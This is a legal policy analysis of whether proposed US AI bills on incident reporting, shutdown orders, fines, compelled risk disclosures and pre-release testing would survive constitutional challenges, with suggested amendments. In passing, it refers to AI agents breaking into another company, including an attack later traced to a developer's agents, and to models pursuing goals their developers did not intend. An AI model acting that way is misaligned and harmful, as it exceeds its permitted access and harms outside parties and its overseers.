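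Congress has good reason to take its time over shutdown powers and licensed assessors, because a badly drafted shutdown order could cut off hospitals, and flaws in a licensing system could last for years. It has much less reason to wait on incident reports, which are less burdensome and would supply the facts that cautious members say they need. Congress could limit a reporting law to three years, as the June draft did for its override of state laws, and use the reports to decide what to do next.

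## Would such a law survive in court?

Rulings on similar laws suggest that most of the duties in the AI bills would survive in court, including confidential incident reports and, in a real emergency, shutdown orders. The parts most likely to fail are the fines that the Secretary of Homeland Security could impose under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and some of the risk assessments that developers would have to publish under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

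### Fines without a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases of the kind English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not fine people for securities fraud in its own in-house proceedings. A penalty meant to punish is a typical common-law remedy, so the defendant can insist on a jury.

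H.R. 9917 has the same weakness. Under the House draft of 13 July, which does not mention a jury, the Secretary would decide after a hearing whether a company had defied an order, and could then "assess" a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court clarified when an agency may still issue fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's system because a company doesn't have to pay until the Justice Department wins a completely new trial, where the company can have a jury. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly, for example by garnishing wages.

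The House draft does not specify how Homeland Security would collect its fines. Federal agencies have a general power to recover unpaid debts by withholding money the government owes the debtor, and this would be easy with a defence contractor like OpenAI. Unless Congress barred such withholding, a fine under the bill would resemble the SEC's more than the FCC's.

The government's best answer is *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed workplace-safety fines without a jury because Congress had created a duty unknown to the common law. A duty to keep an off switch for an AI model is also new. But the *Jarkesy* majority read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly and warned against letting such exceptions displace the general rule. A company would probably win this argument, but it would escape only the fine, since the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the shutdown.

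To copy the FCC's system, Congress would have to do more than add a trial. The FCC may not hold an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. H.R. 9917 would have the Secretary consider "previous violations" when setting a new fine, so Congress would need to limit that to violations a court has confirmed. Penalty notices should also make clear that payment is not yet due. Justice Thomas dissented in the AT&T case because the carriers had paid believing they had to. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports his point that the FCC's own orders had made payment sound compulsory.

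S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, has a different problem, which is the size of its fines. It says only that a violator "shall be fined" at least $1 million a day. It does not let an official impose the fine, so the government would presumably have to sue, and the company could ask for a jury. But a ten-person firm that handed over its paperwork a week late would owe at least $7 million, and the judge could not reduce it. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, although the Supreme Court has not settled whether that protects companies.

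### Compelled reports and published frameworks

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the government may usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions, because the notices concerned services the centres didn't provide and a controversial subject.

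A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested political questions.

The most useful recent ruling concerns two California laws that require large companies to disclose emissions and climate-related financial risks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California groups sued over the laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed some of the duties and blocked others. The table lists the panel's conclusions, as described in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026),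 alongside the nearest equivalents in the AI bills.

| What California required | The panel's preliminary view | Nearest equivalent in the AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Probably valid | A report that a developer's own agents broke into another company |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Probably invalid | A report on an incident at a customer that runs the model itself |
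| Assessments of how climate change may affect the business | Probably invalid | A published assessment of catastrophic risk |

The panel objected to the climate-risk reports because companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A developer that publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is also predicting an uncertain event. The subject is politically contested too, since President Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

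The government could reply that a framework under the FRONTIER Act mostly describes the developer's own tests and procedures, and that the developer chooses the risk thresholds. The duty to follow the framework also regulates conduct, not speech. That reply seems strong enough for a court to uphold required descriptions of tests and safeguards, but a court might well block compulsory forecasts. The clause on outside assessors (IVOs) is more vulnerable to challenge, because a developer would have to publish an outsider's opinion of its precautions even if the developer disagreed.

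A requirement to report incidents confidentially is much safer from a free-speech challenge than a requirement to report them publicly. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected such a challenge to a rule requiring an investment manager to disclose information only to the SEC. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) and H.R. 9917 would both keep reports out of public records. A developer might object that a break-in by a research model is unrelated to any product it sells, so the lenient rules on commercial speech do not apply. That argument would be reasonable against a public report but weak against one that only officials read.

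Evidence may also decide these cases. In the climate case, the panel credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report them. It rejected California's claim that the laws would prevent misleading speech, because the state had not shown that companies were routinely misleading people. Congress could justify requiring incident reports by pointing to the warnings that OpenAI's managers overlooked. It would have much less evidence that published forecasts prevent accidents.

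The closest case about AI itself is undecided. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. In March a federal judge refused to block the law, which remains in force, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret the law would make it publish.

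At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, since the law lists 12 topics without specifying how much detail each requires. Still, California has the better case after the climate ruling, because training data is a fact about the developer's own product. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, also supports the state. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes the institute's brief, which argues for "substantial leeway" for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. A win for California would help Congress defend requirements for factual reports, but would help less with requirements to forecast catastrophes.

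### Is a limit on release a restraint on speech?

S. 2938 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they took part in federal testing. If releasing a model is a form of speech, that rule could be a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion.

Developers would cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) as precedent. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. It held that the code was expression and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion without prompt review by a court. The opinion binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took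 place.

Its reasoning also fits AI models badly. The panel stressed that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas. Researchers study model weights, but nobody reads billions of numbers the way they would read a program. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what the code does. The publisher of an open-weight model would have a better case than a company that only sells access to a hosted one, because the publisher releases the weights themselves.

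S. 2938 is also easier to defend than the export rules in *Bernstein* because officials cannot refuse a release on the grounds that they dislike the model or its answers. The developer only has to take part in the testing. The objection would be stronger if the Department of Energy used an unfinished test to delay a release for months.

Recent rulings also suggest that judges will accept some heavy regulation of software that carries speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress was worried about data collection, not the content of the videos. A judge in California has since declined to block limits on personalised social media feeds (Law360, *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*). A testing law aimed at hacking and loss of control could rely on the same distinction.

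### A shutdown before any hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond first. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest in acting without them.

In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize food it considered rotten without a prior hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld orders that immediately stopped mining operations when they endangered the public. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, the same deadline H.R. 9917 sets for answering a company's petition. The shutdown power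 would therefore probably survive a challenge to the statute as a whole.

A court could still strike down a particular order, because H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary act once an incident "has occurred", even if the danger has passed. If an attack had ended before the developer traced it to its agents, as happened at Hugging Face, the government would struggle to explain why it could not take two days to hear from the company before shutting a model down. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend, since it normally requires notice first.

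Two 2026 rulings on the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic show how much the outcome depends on the facts. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied *Mathews* and found no emergency that justified skipping notice. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access models after the military deployed them, and the government offered no contrary evidence. A short exchange of letters could have corrected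 that mistake, which is a good argument for hearing from a developer before a shutdown too.

The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. An order under H.R. 9917 would be just as vulnerable if officials used a minor incident as an excuse to punish a critic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

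The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on the second statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority gave the department more deference on national security and held that a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, so its warning that the ruling makes procurement law "potentially coercive" warrants some caution. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

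Companies would have to challenge a shutdown order under H.R. 9917 in the D.C. Circuit, so this ruling helps the government. It may help less than it seems to, because the Pentagon was deciding what its own suppliers could use, whereas a shutdown would stop sales to everybody. In August, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had also ruled that officials must have a "particularized need" for urgency before they can label a company a security risk without notice. Judge Lin relied on that decision.

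The Anthropic case also shows how slow court review can be. The company filed its petition on 9 March and got a decision 200 days later, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation during the case, partly because they saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A frontier model could be out of date before its developer won in court, so a quick hearing inside the department matters more than the right to sue.

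A developer might also claim that a shutdown order takes its property, so the government must compensate it. That claim would usually fail, because the developer keeps its model and courts seldom require compensation when the government stops a dangerous activity. Even if the claim succeeded, the court would normally award money and leave the power to order shutdowns in place.

### Inspections and demands for model weights

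The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches protect businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, although they can get one with much less evidence than the police need to search a house. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest records, it held that a business must have a chance to contest a demand for its records before a neutral decision-maker, and that officials can't punish it for refusing until it has had that chance. The Court has exempted only a few industries with a history of close regulation from these requirements, such as mining and gun dealing, and AI is not one of them.

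H.R. 9917 would allow an on-site inspection to check that a company had carried out an order. The House draft does not mention warrants, but a court would probably assume that inspectors must get one when a company refuses. That reading would let the clause survive in court without slowing inspectors much.

S. 2938 is at greater legal risk, because a developer that refused to hand over its code, training data or weights would face daily fines with no way to object first. The government could argue that handing over information for safety tests is a normal condition of selling a potentially dangerous product, as it is for new medicines. That argument is weaker for a model still in training, and the bill's duties may begin at that stage.

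The weights are also trade secrets, which the law treats as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim if it gave the government data knowing how officials might use or disclose it, but could claim compensation if officials broke a promise of secrecy. S. 2938 is unclear about whether the government must keep the weights secret, so a developer would not know what it was agreeing to.

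### Vague terms

A law is too vague if people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can apply it however they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, because companies can get legal advice or ask the regulator.

H.R. 9917 depends partly on whether a model pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". An agent's goal can be hard to establish before a report is due, as it was in the Hugging Face case, but a court would probably find enough guidance in the draft's four examples. Vagueness matters even less for the largest fines, because a company could incur them only after receiving an order that specified what it had to do.

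The word "participate" in S. 2938 is a bigger problem because it leaves unclear whether a developer may release a model before its tests are finished. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of a new policy on indecency. A court could likewise throw out a penalty against the first developer to misread S. 2938 and still leave the testing programme in place. Courts would hold the Hawley–Murphy liability bill to a stricter standard of clarity because it creates crimes.

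### Thresholds that change every year

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security rewrite the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year. A company could object that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court has struck down a grant of power to the executive branch on that ground only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy fund for which the FCC sets companies' contributions every quarter, because the statute gave the agency enough guidance.

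The House draft also gives some guidance, requiring the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities and how companies make their weights available. But the list ends with any other factor the Secretary finds relevant, and the draft sets no threshold for how dangerous a technology must be before the law covers it. The clause would probably survive in court anyway. H.R. 9477 is less likely to be struck down, because it ties the Commerce Department's choice of models to significant risks to national security or public safety.

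*Loper Bright* (2024) would affect how courts read the bill more than whether it survives. The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. H.R. 9917 expressly lets the department define the covered companies and technologies, but not covered incidents, so a court would interpret the testing exclusion without deferring to the department.

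*Consumers' Research* also helps support the legality of the FRONTIER Act's use of private assessors. The subsidy fund relies on a private company to do its calculations, and the Supreme Court allowed this because the FCC has the final say. An IVO's position would be similar because the Commerce Department would license it and an unfavourable report alone would not stop a release.

### Changes that would make the bills safer

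The table ranks the challenges from strongest to weakest. The estimates are rough because no court has ruled on a law quite like these bills.

| Challenge | Most exposed clause | Chance of success | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury trial | Fines under H.R. 9917 | More likely than not | Require the government to win a jury trial before a company has to pay |
| Compelled speech | Published forecasts and IVO reports under the FRONTIER Act | About even | Publish facts and test results, and send forecasts to Commerce in confidence |
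| Due process | Shutdown orders under H.R. 9917 | Good if the danger has passed, poor in an emergency | Require a continuing danger, share unclassified evidence and set an end date |
| Searches and trade secrets | Demands for weights under S. 2938 | Fair | Let the developer object to a judge before fines start, and promise secrecy |
| Vagueness | "Participate" in S. 2938 | Fair for a first fine, poor against the programme | State which steps a developer must finish before release |
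| Prior restraint | The ban on release in S. 2938 | Low, but higher for open-weight models | Set a deadline for the government's tests |
| Delegation | Yearly thresholds in H.R. 9917 | Very low | State what level of danger the thresholds should reflect |

The government would give up little by making most of these changes. The change to the FRONTIER Act would be a real loss, because the public would no longer see how likely a developer thinks a catastrophe is. Commerce could limit that loss by publishing the IVOs' reports itself, since the First Amendment does not stop the government from expressing its own view of a company's precautions.

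Congress should also add a severability clause, an instruction to courts to keep the rest of a law if one part is struck down. Neither the House draft of H.R. 9917 nor the Senate text of S. 2938 has one. Courts often keep the valid parts of a law without such a clause, but not always. In the climate case, a trial judge must now decide whether California's reporting duties can survive without the part on third-party emissions. WilmerHale warns that if they can't, the whole emissions law could be struck down.
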